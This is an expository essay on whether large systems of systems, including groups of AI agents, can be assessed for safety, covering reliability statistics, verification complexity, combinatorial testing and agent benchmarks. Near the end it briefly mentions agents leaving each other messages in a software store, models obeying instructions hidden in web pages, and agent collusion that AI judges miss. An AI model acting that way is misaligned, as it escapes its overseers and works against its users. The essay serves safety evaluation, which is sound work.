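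An infinite number of cases can sometimes be assessed together. The formula for the climate units, for example, covers every starting temperature and any number of units in one line of algebra. But the cases cannot all be tested one by one, because every set of tests covers a bounded number of configurations, as Peleska points out in *Industrial-Strength Model-Based Testing* (2013). Peleska, whose team develops testing tools for aircraft, trains and cars, considers it infeasible to examine every state of a system of systems even before its membership changes.

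### The production cell

Kabir and Papadopoulos illustrate their approach with the cell of three robots, which is small enough to check completely. Each robot has three tools that either work or don't, so it can be in 2³ = 8 conditions. The controller can assign the three jobs to the three robots in 3! = 6 ways. The cell therefore has 8³ × 3! = 3,072 combinations of tool condition and assignment.

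Kabir and Papadopoulos's model gives each combination one of three verdicts: the current assignment works, the controller must reassign the jobs, or no assignment works and the cell must stop. They report the results for six combinations, but a computer can check all 3,072 almost instantly. The current assignment works in 384, a new assignment would work in 1,098, and the cell must stop in 1,590. The designers still cannot predict which assignment the controller will make, but they don't have to if they have checked them all.

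Ten robots with ten tools each have (2¹⁰)¹⁰ × 10!, or about 5 × 10³⁶, combinations, too many for any computer to list. But a program can quickly check whether any particular cell of this size can do its work. This is a matching problem, in which each robot must get a different job it can do.

The program assigns jobs one robot at a time and moves earlier robots to other jobs when necessary. In one of Kabir and Papadopoulos's tests, robot 1 can drill and tighten, robot 2 can drill, insert and tighten, and robot 3 can only tighten. Suppose the program first gives tightening to robot 1 and inserting to robot 2. Robot 3 cannot drill, so the program moves robot 1 to drilling and gives tightening to robot 3. In another test, robots 1 and 3 can only tighten, so the cell must stop even though robot 2 can still drill and insert. For each robot it places, the program checks each working tool at most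 once, so ten robots with ten tools each need at most about 10 × 100 = 1,000 steps.

Güdemann, Ortmeier and Reif (2006) introduced the cell in *Safety and Dependability Analysis of Self-Adaptive Systems*, where they looked for the smallest sets of broken tools that can stop production for good. Among the 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of the nine tools, they found six such sets of three and nine of four. They do not mention matching, but these are exactly the smallest sets that make a matching impossible. Three broken tools are enough if they all belong to one robot or are all of one kind. Four are enough if they leave two robots able to do only the same job. The same reasoning shows that a cell of ten robots has 167,960 of these smallest sets, and a program can generate them without searching all 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets.

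Whether engineers can assess the configurations therefore depends on more than their number. The cell is easy to assess because its structure is known: a job needs one working tool, and a broken tool on one robot does not affect the others. Nobody has such a description for vehicles or agents that have never interacted.

Even in the cell, matching only checks whether a workable assignment exists. When Güdemann and colleagues also allowed the controller to fail, a failed controller and a single broken tool were enough to stop production. Habermaier, Eberhardinger and colleagues (2015), in *Runtime Model-Based Safety Analysis of Self-Organizing Systems with S#*, considered damage to the workpiece. A single fault that matching would not find can cause this damage, such as a cart going to the wrong robot or a robot missing the message about its new job.

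### How many runs each configuration needs

Without such a shortcut, engineers have to run a configuration to see what happens, and one successful run proves little if the outcome depends on timing or chance. Suppose a configuration fails in 1 run in 10,000. The probability that it completes N runs without failure is 0.9999^N, which is about 90% for 1,000 runs, 37% for 10,000 and 5% for 30,000. An engineer who has seen 30,000 runs without a failure can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the number of runs needed for 95% confidence is about three divided by the failure rate.

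The rule assumes that the failure rate stays the same throughout the test, which is doubtful for systems that learn. It also covers only one configuration. Testing all 3,072 combinations in the production cell 30,000 times each would take about 92 million runs, or 175 years at one run a minute. Some bad combinations would probably still pass, since one that fails on average once in 10,000 runs has a 5% chance of completing all 30,000 without a failure. An engineer would need about 110,000 runs of each combination to be 95% confident that no combination this unreliable passes.

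Testing the mix of configurations that occurs in normal use would take fewer runs. If 30,000 runs produced no failures, that would put an upper limit on the average failure rate across the mix. But a configuration that occurs once in 100,000 runs could fail every time, and there would be a 74% chance that it never came up in the test. The result would also stop being valid when the mix changed.

### Very low failure rates

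One failure in 10,000 flights would be far too many for an aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before it fails. They calculated that a tester with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

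A requirement of no more than one failure per billion hours is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure in 30 years. Each aircraft is also likely to have many systems that must meet this requirement.

Testers cannot avoid long tests by fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure had fallen to 0.08% per input after programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to show up. Littlewood and Strigini add that a fix can introduce a new fault, so testers must run the repaired program for a long time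 before they can trust it again. In a system of systems, another owner's update might arrive long before testers have finished testing the previous one.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what an observer should believe after a period without failures. If the observer starts with no opinion and watches a program run for T hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failure is T/(T + t). After 1,000 hours there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of another billion. The observer would have to watch the program run for a billion hours without failure before giving it an even chance of running for another billion.

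An observer with good reason to trust the program beforehand would need less testing. One possible source of trust that Littlewood and Strigini consider is experience with similar products. If n earlier products all met the standard, an observer who began with no opinion should expect the next to meet it with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). If twenty configurations out of twenty met the standard, the probability for the next one would be 21/22, or about 95%. This calculation assumes that the new configuration is similar to the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

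Computers have since become much faster, and in a follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that very long simulated tests are now feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the method for judging the results can be trusted. They also deny having set a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. How much testing is feasible depends on the system and the money available. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the safety standard IEC 61508 also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate through such tests.

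These arguments are strongest where a failure could kill people. For an agent that places group food orders, one failure in 1,000 orders may be acceptable, and 3,000 runs without failure would support a claim that the failure rate is no higher than that for one configuration.

### Failures that occur together

Butler and Finelli show how much a system's probability of failure can depend on whether its components fail independently. In their example, three versions of a program vote on each result, so the group fails only if at least two versions are wrong. If each version fails independently once in a million executions, the group fails about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, its probability of failure is about one in 100 million per hour. If the failures are not independent, the hourly probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

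To find the true value, testers have to measure joint failures directly, and these can be extremely rare. Suppose each of two versions has a probability of 10⁻⁵ of failing in an hour. If they failed independently, the probability of a joint failure would be about 10⁻¹⁰. If it is really 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher, testers could run the versions for 100 years and most likely see no joint failure. They might then wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently.

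Joint failures also increase the work of analysing faults on paper. There are n!/(t!(n − t)!) ways to choose t faults from n possible faults. Ten vehicles with 20 possible faults each have 200 faults, which form 19,900 pairs, 1.3 million sets of three and 65 million sets of four.

In a conventional machine, analysts can often ignore larger sets of faults, because many independent faults rarely occur together. Habermaier and colleagues explain that analysts cannot do this for systems that reorganise themselves. Such systems can compensate for small numbers of faults, so analysts have to study large sets to find out where this ability ends. In the production cell, checking every broken tool and every pair of broken tools would reveal nothing that stops production. The cell with ten robots can survive any nine broken tools, and of the 17 trillion sets of ten, only 20 stop it.

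If an extra fault never helps, analysts can skip many sets of faults, because any set that contains a fatal set is also fatal, and any part of a harmless set is also harmless. That condition holds for broken tools but not for the two climate units, since the temperature settles when one of them breaks. Even in the production cell, analysts have to find the smallest fatal sets again after each reconfiguration, because those sets can change when a robot joins or leaves.

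Johnson and Butler conclude in *Design for Validation* that accurate reliability analysis is tractable only if a model contains few interacting components and their failures affect each other in simple ways. An aircraft maker can design for these conditions, but they are much harder to achieve in an open system.

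## Is complete assessment impossible or only too expensive?

The claim that nobody can assess every combination of systems in advance can mean three things. The list of combinations may be too long, or even endless. The problem may be intractable, so that as systems are added, every method eventually needs more resources than anyone could realistically have. Or it may be undecidable, so that no single procedure can answer every case, even with unlimited resources. A long list doesn't show that the problem is intractable or undecidable. Engineers can work out exactly which sets of broken tools stop the production cell with ten robots, even though it has far too many combinations to list.

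### From "infinite" to "impossible"

Kabir and Papadopoulos argue that current techniques cannot fully certify systems of systems in advance, because these systems are both unpredictable and have an "infinity of configurations".

An infinite number of cases does not by itself support this conclusion, because one proof can cover infinitely many cases, as the formula for the climate units did. A proof can also rule out deadlock in the seat-reservation program for any number of processes. Suppose every process locks the payment record first and the seat record second, and keeps both until it has finished. Only one process at a time can hold the payment record. That process can always get the seat record too, because no other process can hold the seat record without holding the payment record. It therefore finishes, and another process takes its turn.

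The proof requires every process to follow the rule, so deadlock can happen again if a newcomer locks the seat record first. Unpredictability is therefore the stronger part of Kabir and Papadopoulos's argument. A single unknown member can invalidate a safety proof, but the proof may still hold for an endless variety of groups made from known programs. Their conclusion is right for members whose behaviour nobody knows or can restrict, but because of that unpredictability rather than the number of configurations.

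### State explosion in a group of fixed size

Because of state explosion, checking a group of systems can take a very large amount of computation even when engineers know how many members it has and what program each one runs. If each of n systems can be in k states, the group has kⁿ joint states, so twenty vehicles with eight states each have about 10¹⁸.

In model checking, a program explores every step a group of systems could take and looks for violations of the requirements. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla's *Automatic Verification Of Finite State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* describes a method whose running time is proportional to the size of the graph of joint states. This is efficient for a given graph, but each added vehicle with eight states can make the graph eight times as large.

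A checker can avoid storing the graph. Ten vehicles have 8¹⁰ = 2³⁰ joint states, and a shortest route to a collision never repeats a joint state, so it has fewer than 2³⁰ steps. The checker picks a halfway state and tests whether the group can get from the start to that state within 2²⁹ steps, and from there to the collision within another 2²⁹. It splits each half in the same way, using the same memory for the second half as for the first. After 30 rounds of splitting, only single steps remain, so the checker stores at most about 30 halfway states at once. However, it may have to try a billion halfway states each time it splits a route, which takes far longer than exploring the graph.

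This method shows that the problem belongs to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The problem is also PSPACE-complete, which means that anyone who could solve it quickly could solve every problem in PSPACE quickly. This is because small systems can serve as the memory cells of a computer. If each system stores one symbol and exchanges messages with its neighbours, n systems can carry out any computation that fits into n cells. A fast way to predict the behaviour of every such group would therefore predict the results of all those computations quickly too. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

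Even very simple systems can fail in combination. Thirty devices, each either on or off, can be linked like the digits of a binary counter, with a fault that appears only when all thirty are on. At one step a second, the group would run correctly for 34 years before it failed.

A regular structure can make even an enormous group easy to check. In the dining philosophers problem, a standard example of deadlock, each philosopher is a process in a ring. Each needs two forks and shares one with each neighbour. In 1995, researchers described how to check a ring of 10²⁰ philosophers. Their method replaces a stretch of the ring with a smaller process that behaves the same towards its neighbours, and repeats this until little of the ring is left.

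### Groups of every size

An open system has no fixed number of members, so engineers would like to know whether it could fail at any size. Apt and Kozen proved in 1986 that this question is undecidable in general, even if every member has only finitely many states. Esparza sketches a proof in *Keeping a Crowd Safe* (2014).

Esparza's argument uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer whose head reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time. Esparza replaces each cell with a small program that stores the cell's symbol, whether the head is there and, if so, the machine's state. When the head moves, the program sends the machine's state to its left or right neighbour. N programs in a row therefore act as a tape with N cells.

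A group "fails" when the machine reaches its final state. If the machine ever does, it has used a finite number of cells, so a large enough group will fail. If it never does, no group will fail. A procedure that could decide whether groups of every size are safe could therefore decide whether any given computation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

Engineers can still check groups of one system, two systems, three systems and so on, and they will eventually find a failure if one is possible. But the search never ends if no failure is possible, and even after finding a million group sizes safe, they cannot tell whether the next size is safe.

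The question becomes decidable if the number of systems is limited and each has finitely many states. For example, a crossroads might have room for 50 vehicles, which leaves 50 group sizes to check. Checking them all may still be intractable. Undecidability matters more for AI agents, since there is no obvious limit to how many can interact. Even for them, it rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every program.

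### When a small group can stand for all sizes

According to *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* (Guillou, Sangnier and Sznajder, 2024), Apt and Kozen's proof depends on the members having identities and a fixed communication structure. The programs in the row must be able to distinguish their left neighbour from their right. If all members run the same program and cannot tell each other apart, many questions become decidable, because only the number of members in each state matters.

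Suppose a warehouse has identical robots that all start in a waiting state. When two waiting robots meet, one starts leading and the other starts following. When two leading robots meet, one of them gets stuck. No other meeting has any effect. To find out whether a robot can ever get stuck, an engineer lists the states that robots can reach. The engineer starts with "waiting", then adds "leading" and "following" because two waiting robots can meet. With enough robots, two can be leading at once, so the engineer also adds "stuck".

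For a program with s states, this list is complete after at most s rounds, and no group of any size can reach a state that isn't on it. The method works because if one member can reach a state, then in a large enough group any number of members can, which Guillou and colleagues call the "copycat property". In the warehouse, it takes four robots to produce two leaders, so a tester who tried only groups of two and three would miss the failure.

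Esparza compares how much computation such checks require when members communicate in different ways. In some versions, one member starts as a leader.

| How members communicate | Cost of checking every group size |
|---|---|
| Two members meet, and all start alike | Polynomial time |
| Two members meet, and one starts as leader | Exponential memory |
| Shared store without a lock, and all start alike | Polynomial time |
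| Shared store without a lock, with a leader | NP-complete |
| Shared store with a lock | Exponential memory |
| Broadcast to everyone | Decidable, but the time outgrows every tower of exponents |

Polynomial time grows no faster than a fixed power of the program's size, which is usually manageable. NP-complete problems have solutions that are quick to check, but nobody knows a fast way to find them in every case.

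A lock lets one member use the store while the others wait. Esparza points out that locks are risky in vehicle networks and other systems that members can leave at any time, because a member might leave while holding the lock and block everyone else. Doing without locks avoids this risk and makes these systems easier to check, but a group without locks can do less.

Broadcast is at the other extreme. The problem is decidable because adding members never makes a failure unreachable, since the extra members might stay silent. A checker can therefore work backwards from the smallest groups in which something has gone wrong to the groups that could lead to them. This search always finishes, but it could take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

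Designers can sometimes avoid this much computation. Guillou and colleagues study programs that are never in a state where they can both send and receive messages. They consider this restriction natural for threads in Java, where a suspended thread does nothing until another wakes it. Under this restriction, a checker can determine in polynomial time whether some number of threads could ever put one of them into a given bad state, even if the threads can broadcast messages.

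Some groups also have a cut-off, a size at which checking can stop because the result holds for all larger groups. Guillou and colleagues give the example of identical programs that pass a token around a ring. The token carries no message, so a program cannot use it to learn the ring's size, and checking small rings is enough to prove many properties for every ring. But Baumeister, Eichler and colleagues (2024) note in *Parameterized Verification of Round-based Distributed Algorithms via Extended Threshold Automata* that the problem becomes undecidable if the token can carry a single bit.

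A source of unique names has the same effect. *Parameterized Reachability for Register Machines with Data* (Abdulla, Atig and colleagues, 2026) studies identical programs that communicate through shared registers. Checking every group size is PSPACE-complete, but it becomes undecidable if every value a program generates must be new. The programs can then use these values as names, elect a leader and arrange the others in a chain. Two shared registers and two private ones per program are enough. Real programs often label messages and sessions with numbers meant to be unique, so a group of identical programs is not necessarily easy to check.

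### Which real systems come close

Computer hardware comes closest to meeting these conditions. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of data, and the caches in a computer must agree on which copies are up to date. Esparza explains that the caches play symmetrical roles and need no identities. Programs with many identical threads also fit the conditions well, and researchers have verified the safety of a large number of them.

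Some methods can allow for members that break the rules. Baumeister and colleagues automatically verified a consensus algorithm and a blockchain protocol, both designed to let a group agree on a decision even if some of its members are faulty. The models limit the number of faulty members, typically to less than a third of the group. Such a proof can cover members whose programs nobody has seen, but only up to that limit and only for the properties the engineers specified.

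Their method is not guaranteed to finish on every protocol, because the general problem is undecidable. Baumeister and colleagues argue that this matters little in practice, since a guarantee to finish within a thousand years is no more useful to an engineer than no guarantee. The method still produced results on this undecidable problem, while some decidable problems in the table cannot practically be solved for large programs.

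Vehicles at a crossroads meet some of the conditions. Esparza notes that anonymity is desirable in vehicle networks, because identities would let others track individual cars. Vehicles from different makers run different programs, but if the programs are known, engineers can treat them as one program whose first step is to choose a maker. If another maker joins, the engineers have to repeat the check. They also have to reduce positions and speeds to a finite number of states without leaving out anything that could cause a collision.

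Copies of an AI agent are a poorer match, although they share a model. An agent with a growing file of notes can do much more than count, and Esparza points out that the problem becomes undecidable for groups that broadcast or use a lock once each member can keep a count with no upper limit.

### Spera's hardness result and P versus NP

Spera's minimal unsafe sets, which are dangerous combinations of capabilities that include none unnecessary to the danger, raise a different problem of computing time. Spera presents a theorem that deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete. If the theorem is correct, no program can decide this quickly in every case unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class whose "yes" answers can be checked in polynomial time, and coNP is the class whose "no" answers can be.

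The theorem fails because a quick test exists. An engineer computes the closure of the set to confirm that it contains something forbidden, then removes each capability in turn and confirms that the closure of the rest does not. For a set of ten capabilities, this takes eleven runs of Spera's own fast procedure. If the theorem were correct, this test would prove that P = NP. Spera mistakenly based the proof on another supposedly coNP-complete problem, which a similar test also solves quickly.

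Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can still take too long because there can be so many, and even a proof that P = NP would not reduce their number. Suppose a forbidden export needs 20 approvals, and either of two capabilities is enough to obtain each approval. An agent that starts with one capability from each pair can reach the export, and no smaller selection is enough. These 40 capabilities therefore form 2²⁰, or about a million, minimal unsafe sets. With 50 approvals, there are about 10¹⁵.

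P versus NP does matter for the related question of how few starting capabilities are enough to reach something forbidden. One special case of this question is the well-known hard problem of finding the smallest selection that contains at least one item from each of several groups. So if P ≠ NP, no method can answer the question quickly in every case.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on 3 December 2026 that P versus NP was still open. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had considered proving this a "warmup" for P versus NP since the late 1970s. It is unclear whether the result will help solve P versus NP.

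Finding out whether P = NP might not change much for engineers. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), expects that P ≠ NP but notes that programs could still work well on the cases people care about. If P = NP, the polynomial-time method might still be too slow to use. Either way, checking communicating systems might remain intractable, because it can be PSPACE-complete, and PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as those in NP and may be harder.

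### Predicting without simulating

Engineers sometimes need to know only what will happen from one particular starting point. They can run a simulation, but there may be no faster way to find out. A process is called computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its outcome much faster than by going through its steps. Bedau's definition of weak emergence relies on a similar idea.

In 1997, the physicist Cristopher Moore studied grids in which every cell adopts the state of the majority of its neighbours. He proved that in three or more dimensions, patterns on such a grid can reproduce the logic circuits of a computer. Unless a widely believed conjecture is false, engineers therefore have no general way to predict these grids much faster than by simulating them, even though the rule is simple and even with a huge number of processors.

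But it may not be necessary to predict every cell. In 2004, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and found simpler rules for how the blocks change in many one-dimensional grids, including one that can carry out any computation. Some irreducible processes are therefore predictable if an observer ignores the fine detail.

In a simple model of traffic, a coarse description, the fraction of the road that cars occupy, is enough to predict the long-run average flow without a simulation. The road is a ring of cells, each empty or occupied by one car, and at every step each car moves forward if the cell ahead is empty. If cars occupy 30% of the cells, they all eventually move at every step. If they occupy 70%, each empty cell eventually lets one car move per step, so 30 out of every 70 cars move, or about 43%. The cars' starting positions don't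 affect either result.

Whether a coarse description helps with safety depends on the type of failure. It could have given warning of Waymo's backlog during the power cut, because predicting the queue takes only two rates, not the position of every car. But average traffic flow can't be used to predict whether a particular van will hit a particular taxi, because collisions depend on details that a coarse description leaves out.

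### What a worst-case result says about one system

A proof that a problem is intractable or undecidable shows that every general method fails on some cases, but a particular crossroads may not be one of them. The proofs use groups of systems designed to work as computers, whereas people who write traffic rules try to keep them simple.

Wareham and de Haan (2022), in *Viable Algorithmic Options for Creating and Adapting Emergent Software Systems*, found that a single problem can be unsolvable, intractable or tractable, depending on how it is restricted. They studied software that assembles itself from a library of components and rearranges them when conditions change, much as the production cell reassigns its robots. Without restrictions on the software, no procedure can find a correct arrangement in every case. If the software always runs quickly, the problem is solvable but intractable,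 even for methods that only need to be right with high probability (assuming, among other things, that P ≠ NP). Some combinations of further restrictions make it tractable.

Wareham and de Haan reject the "bleak interpretation" that such software is never possible, and mention a working web server built from a library of 30 components. They want software engineers to suggest restrictions that real systems already meet, so that theorists can find out which make the problem tractable.

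This plan is practical for systems whose rules can be written down, such as traffic controllers or cache protocols. Engineers can look for a cut-off, remove a lock or forbid a type of message, and then try to prove that every group is safe. The proof applies to the real machines only as far as the written rules describe them accurately.

A language model's developers can list every number inside it, but they cannot turn those numbers into a short set of rules for how it will respond to a message. The positive results require such rules for each agent, so they do not yet apply to groups of language models. The hardness results require them too, so they do not prove that these groups are impossible to assess.

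## Can a sample of configurations stand for the rest?

Engineers who can't write down the rules of every system can still test configurations, and they may not have to test them all. If each failure depends on only a few features of a configuration, a small set of well-chosen tests can expose the failures, however many configurations exist. This is the strongest reply to the counting argument, and good evidence from conventional software supports it.

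*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a microwave oven that fails when the power is "High" and the time is 20 minutes. The failure depends on only these two factors, so any test that includes both values will reveal it, even if the oven has dozens of other settings.

### How a few dozen tests cover billions of settings

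Suppose each of the three vehicles at the crossroads runs either the old or the new version of its software. There are eight combinations, but four tests are enough to try every pair of versions:

| Test | Car | Van | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old | old | old |
| 2 | old | new | new |
| 3 | new | old | new |
| 4 | new | new | old |

For any two vehicles, all four combinations of old and new versions appear somewhere in their columns. A set of tests has t-way coverage if every combination of values of any t parameters appears in at least one test, and the table of tests is called a covering array. This table has two-way coverage, but it would miss a failure that occurs only when all three vehicles have the new version.

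The reduction in tests grows with the number of parameters, because each test covers many combinations at once. Ten vehicles with two versions each have 1,024 configurations, and a single test covers 120 trios of vehicles. NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards agency, includes an array of 13 tests that covers every three-way combination of ten two-value parameters. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Testing* gives a larger example, a system with 34 on-off switches and therefore 2³⁴, or about 17 billion, possible settings. For this system, 33 tests are enough if no failure involves more than three switches, and 85 are enough if none involves more than four.

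A rough calculation with random tests shows why adding switches requires few extra tests. There are 5,984 ways to choose three of the 34 switches and eight ways to set each trio, which makes 47,872 combinations. A test that sets every switch at random misses any given combination with probability 7/8. After N such tests, the average number of combinations still missing is 47,872 × (7/8)^N, which falls below one at N = 81. Since no set of tests can miss a fraction of a combination, at least one set of 81 tests must miss none. Careful design reduces this to 33. Doubling the number of switches to 68 multiplies the number of possible settings by 17 billion, but the same calculation gives 97 tests, only 16 more.

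The number of tests needed for t-way coverage is generally proportional to vᵗ × log n, for n parameters with v values each. NIST has produced sets of tests for more than 2,000 parameters. The number of tests grows faster with the number of values than with the number of parameters. For 20 parameters with ten values each, Kuhn and colleagues estimate that four-way coverage takes about 20,000 tests, and six-way coverage would take at least a million.

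### How many factors real failures involve

Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system for scientific data and compared them with earlier studies of other software. NIST's guide adds two kinds of software. The table gives the percentage of failures triggered by no more than the stated number of factors.

| Software | 1 factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | 5 factors | 6 factors |
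|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA data system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

Researchers planted the errors in the collision-avoidance software, while the other failures arose naturally. Testing only pairs of factors would have missed up to 47% of the failures, but none took a combination of more than six factors to trigger. NIST's *Our Research Program* also gives six as the maximum for thousands of failure reports.

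These reports cover only failures that people noticed and could explain. In the medical-device study, just 109 of 342 recalls came with enough information to count the factors. A failure that needs ten factors would be rare and hard to reproduce, so it would be more likely to go unexplained. NIST also notes that as developers remove the simple failures, the remaining ones may involve more factors. However, some of the browser and server reports were ambiguous, and Kuhn and colleagues think their highest counts may be too high.

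According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, several studies found that four- to six-way coverage detected every fault that exhaustive testing did, although it is not guaranteed to find all defects. Such coverage is least reliable for systems built to survive faults. The production cell with ten robots keeps working with any nine tools broken, so a stoppage requires a combination of at least ten factors, and a set of tests with six-way coverage may not include such a combination.

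Coverage also depends on the values the tester chooses. The Ariane 5 rocket's software failed because the rocket's horizontal speed was higher than its predecessor's. Tests that used only the older rocket's speeds would have missed this single-factor failure at any level of coverage.

### Why AI agents are harder to sample

NIST suggests that failures involve few factors because most decisions in a program depend on few variables. Of 7,685 decision points in aircraft software, 74% depended on one variable and 98% on three or fewer. This explanation doesn't apply to a language model, which computes its response from all the text it is given and has no such list of simple decisions. Its failures might still depend on few factors, but NIST's counts come from conventional programs and are weak evidence for that.

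The closest evidence comes from models that classify images or text. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) measured how often such models stay correct when the input is distorted, for example by blur, brightness or zoom. If three distortions, each applied alone, leave a model correct on 90%, 80% and 70% of inputs and act independently, all three together should leave it correct on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4%. But distortions often interact. For example, a model that detects road lanes may cope with fog or motion blur alone but fail when both are present.

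Arif and colleagues therefore trained a second model on tests with one or two distortions and used it to predict the results with three or four. Its predictions had an error below 7%, and the method needed 60–80% fewer runs of the classifier. This suggests that tests of single factors and pairs can contain most of the information about larger combinations, even in a learned system. But the classifiers had no memory and did not interact with other systems, and the researchers had chosen the distortions.

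AI agents also vary from run to run, so a covering array needs more runs, but it is still practical. Suppose a dangerous combination appears in only one of the 33 tests and causes a failure in 1% of runs. By the rule of three, an engineer needs about 300 runs of that test to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Nobody knows beforehand which test it is, so all 33 need about 300 runs each. The total is about 10,000 runs, still far fewer than 17 billion.

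The order of events is a bigger difficulty. Kuhn and colleagues warn that their approach may be less effective for software whose tests depend on sequences of events. Engineers can cover the orders of a fixed list of messages in much the same way as they cover settings. Ten messages can arrive in about 3.6 million orders, but two tests, one in the reverse order of the other, cover both orders of every pair. A calculation like the one for the switches shows that 37 tests are enough to cover every order of any three messages. However, an agent writes its messages in response to what it reads, so a tester can't list them in advance. Nor can a tester list every note that an agent's memory might contain, since there is no limit to what the notes might say.

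Unlisted factors are a worse problem, because no level of coverage includes them. According to OpenAI, the Hugging Face incident required only three factors: impossible tasks, long runs and distracting messages. But to include them in a covering array, a tester would have had to know that agents could leave each other messages in the software store, and then run large groups of agents for days.

### Searching for failures

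Engineers can search for the combinations that cause failures instead of covering all combinations evenly. In the mid-2010s, Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing to look for failures in a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. At each step of a simulated encounter, a search program chooses the disturbances, such as a sensor error or a pilot's late reaction. It scores higher when the aircraft collide or come close, and when the disturbances were likely. Over many encounters, the program learns to find the most likely sequences of disturbances that lead to a collision.

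At the crossroads, for example, the van might hit the taxi after a single sensor error that occurs once in a million trips, or after three ordinary disturbances that each occur once in 50 trips. If the disturbances are independent, all three occur together once in 125,000 trips, so this combination is eight times as likely as the sensor error. Random simulation would need 125,000 trips on average to find it, but a search guided by near misses can find it much faster.

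Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, applied a similar idea to programs built on language models, including a BMW assistant that recommends places to drivers. A request to such an assistant can vary in 13 features, including the type of place, the food, the rating, the tone and the spelling mistakes, which gives 11.7 million combinations. The search starts with 20 random requests and uses an AI model to judge the answers. It then favours the requests that the assistant handled worst, swaps features between them, makes small random changes, and repeats.

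In Sorokin and colleagues' case studies, their search found on average 2.5 times as many failures as existing methods, including random and combinatorial testing. A search can find the same weakness many times, so more failures don't necessarily mean more kinds of failure. Sorokin and colleagues reduce this problem by removing nearly identical requests.

*FLARE* (2026) describes automated tests for groups of language-model agents. Older tools for testing Python programs alter the input byte by byte, which tends to produce formatting errors that stop the program before the agents interact. FLARE's tests revealed failures that depend on interaction, including four in which agents spoke in the wrong order and six in which a conversation exceeded its limit on rounds.

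A failure found by search is useful even if the search missed others, because engineers can try to reproduce and fix it. Finding no failures is weak evidence of safety, because the search may have been poor or the simulation may have left out something that causes failures.

### Faithful and affordable simulation

The most realistic test of a group of agents would use the real tools, accounts and partners, but it would be slow and could do real damage. A faster and safer method is to have a language model simulate the tools. When an agent issues a command to delete a file, for example, the model writes the reply a real computer might give.

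*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that a test takes about 15 minutes with ToolEmu, an early system that uses this method, compared with about eight hours to set up and run with real tools in isolation. But when people checked the failures ToolEmu had flagged, they judged only 68.8% to be real risks.

Testers can catch false alarms by repeating the flagged cases with real tools, but this won't reveal failures that never appear in the simulation, and there may be many. Li and colleagues found consistently more unsafe behaviour in tests with more realistic environments than in simpler tests of similar risks. A simple simulation is therefore better for finding possible failures than for showing that a system is safe.

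Realistic tests are also scarce. Li and colleagues catalogued 40 safety benchmarks for AI agents, published between April 2023 and March 2026. Only five ran real tools in isolated containers or used live systems. Nine tested dangers that come from interaction between agents. The results of such tests can be hard to judge. Li and colleagues report that the researchers who built the Colosseum benchmark found that AI judges were not good enough at detecting collusion.

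Results on one benchmark may not predict results on another, even for single agents. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks and compared the safety rankings. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. The rankings differed partly because the benchmarks measure different things. A model that refuses harmful requests from its user may still obey harmful instructions hidden in a web page. A company that chose partners for its agent by their rank on one benchmark could easily choose unsafe ones.

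### Tests with unfamiliar partners

In an open system, an agent will meet partners that its makers have never seen. Agents that trained together may do well because they share habits, and then fail with unfamiliar partners. In 2021, DeepMind released Melting Pot, a collection of more than 80 test scenarios for this problem. Each scenario puts agents in a game they trained on, but with partners they did not train with. The games involve sharing resources, dividing work, and conflicts between individual and group interests.

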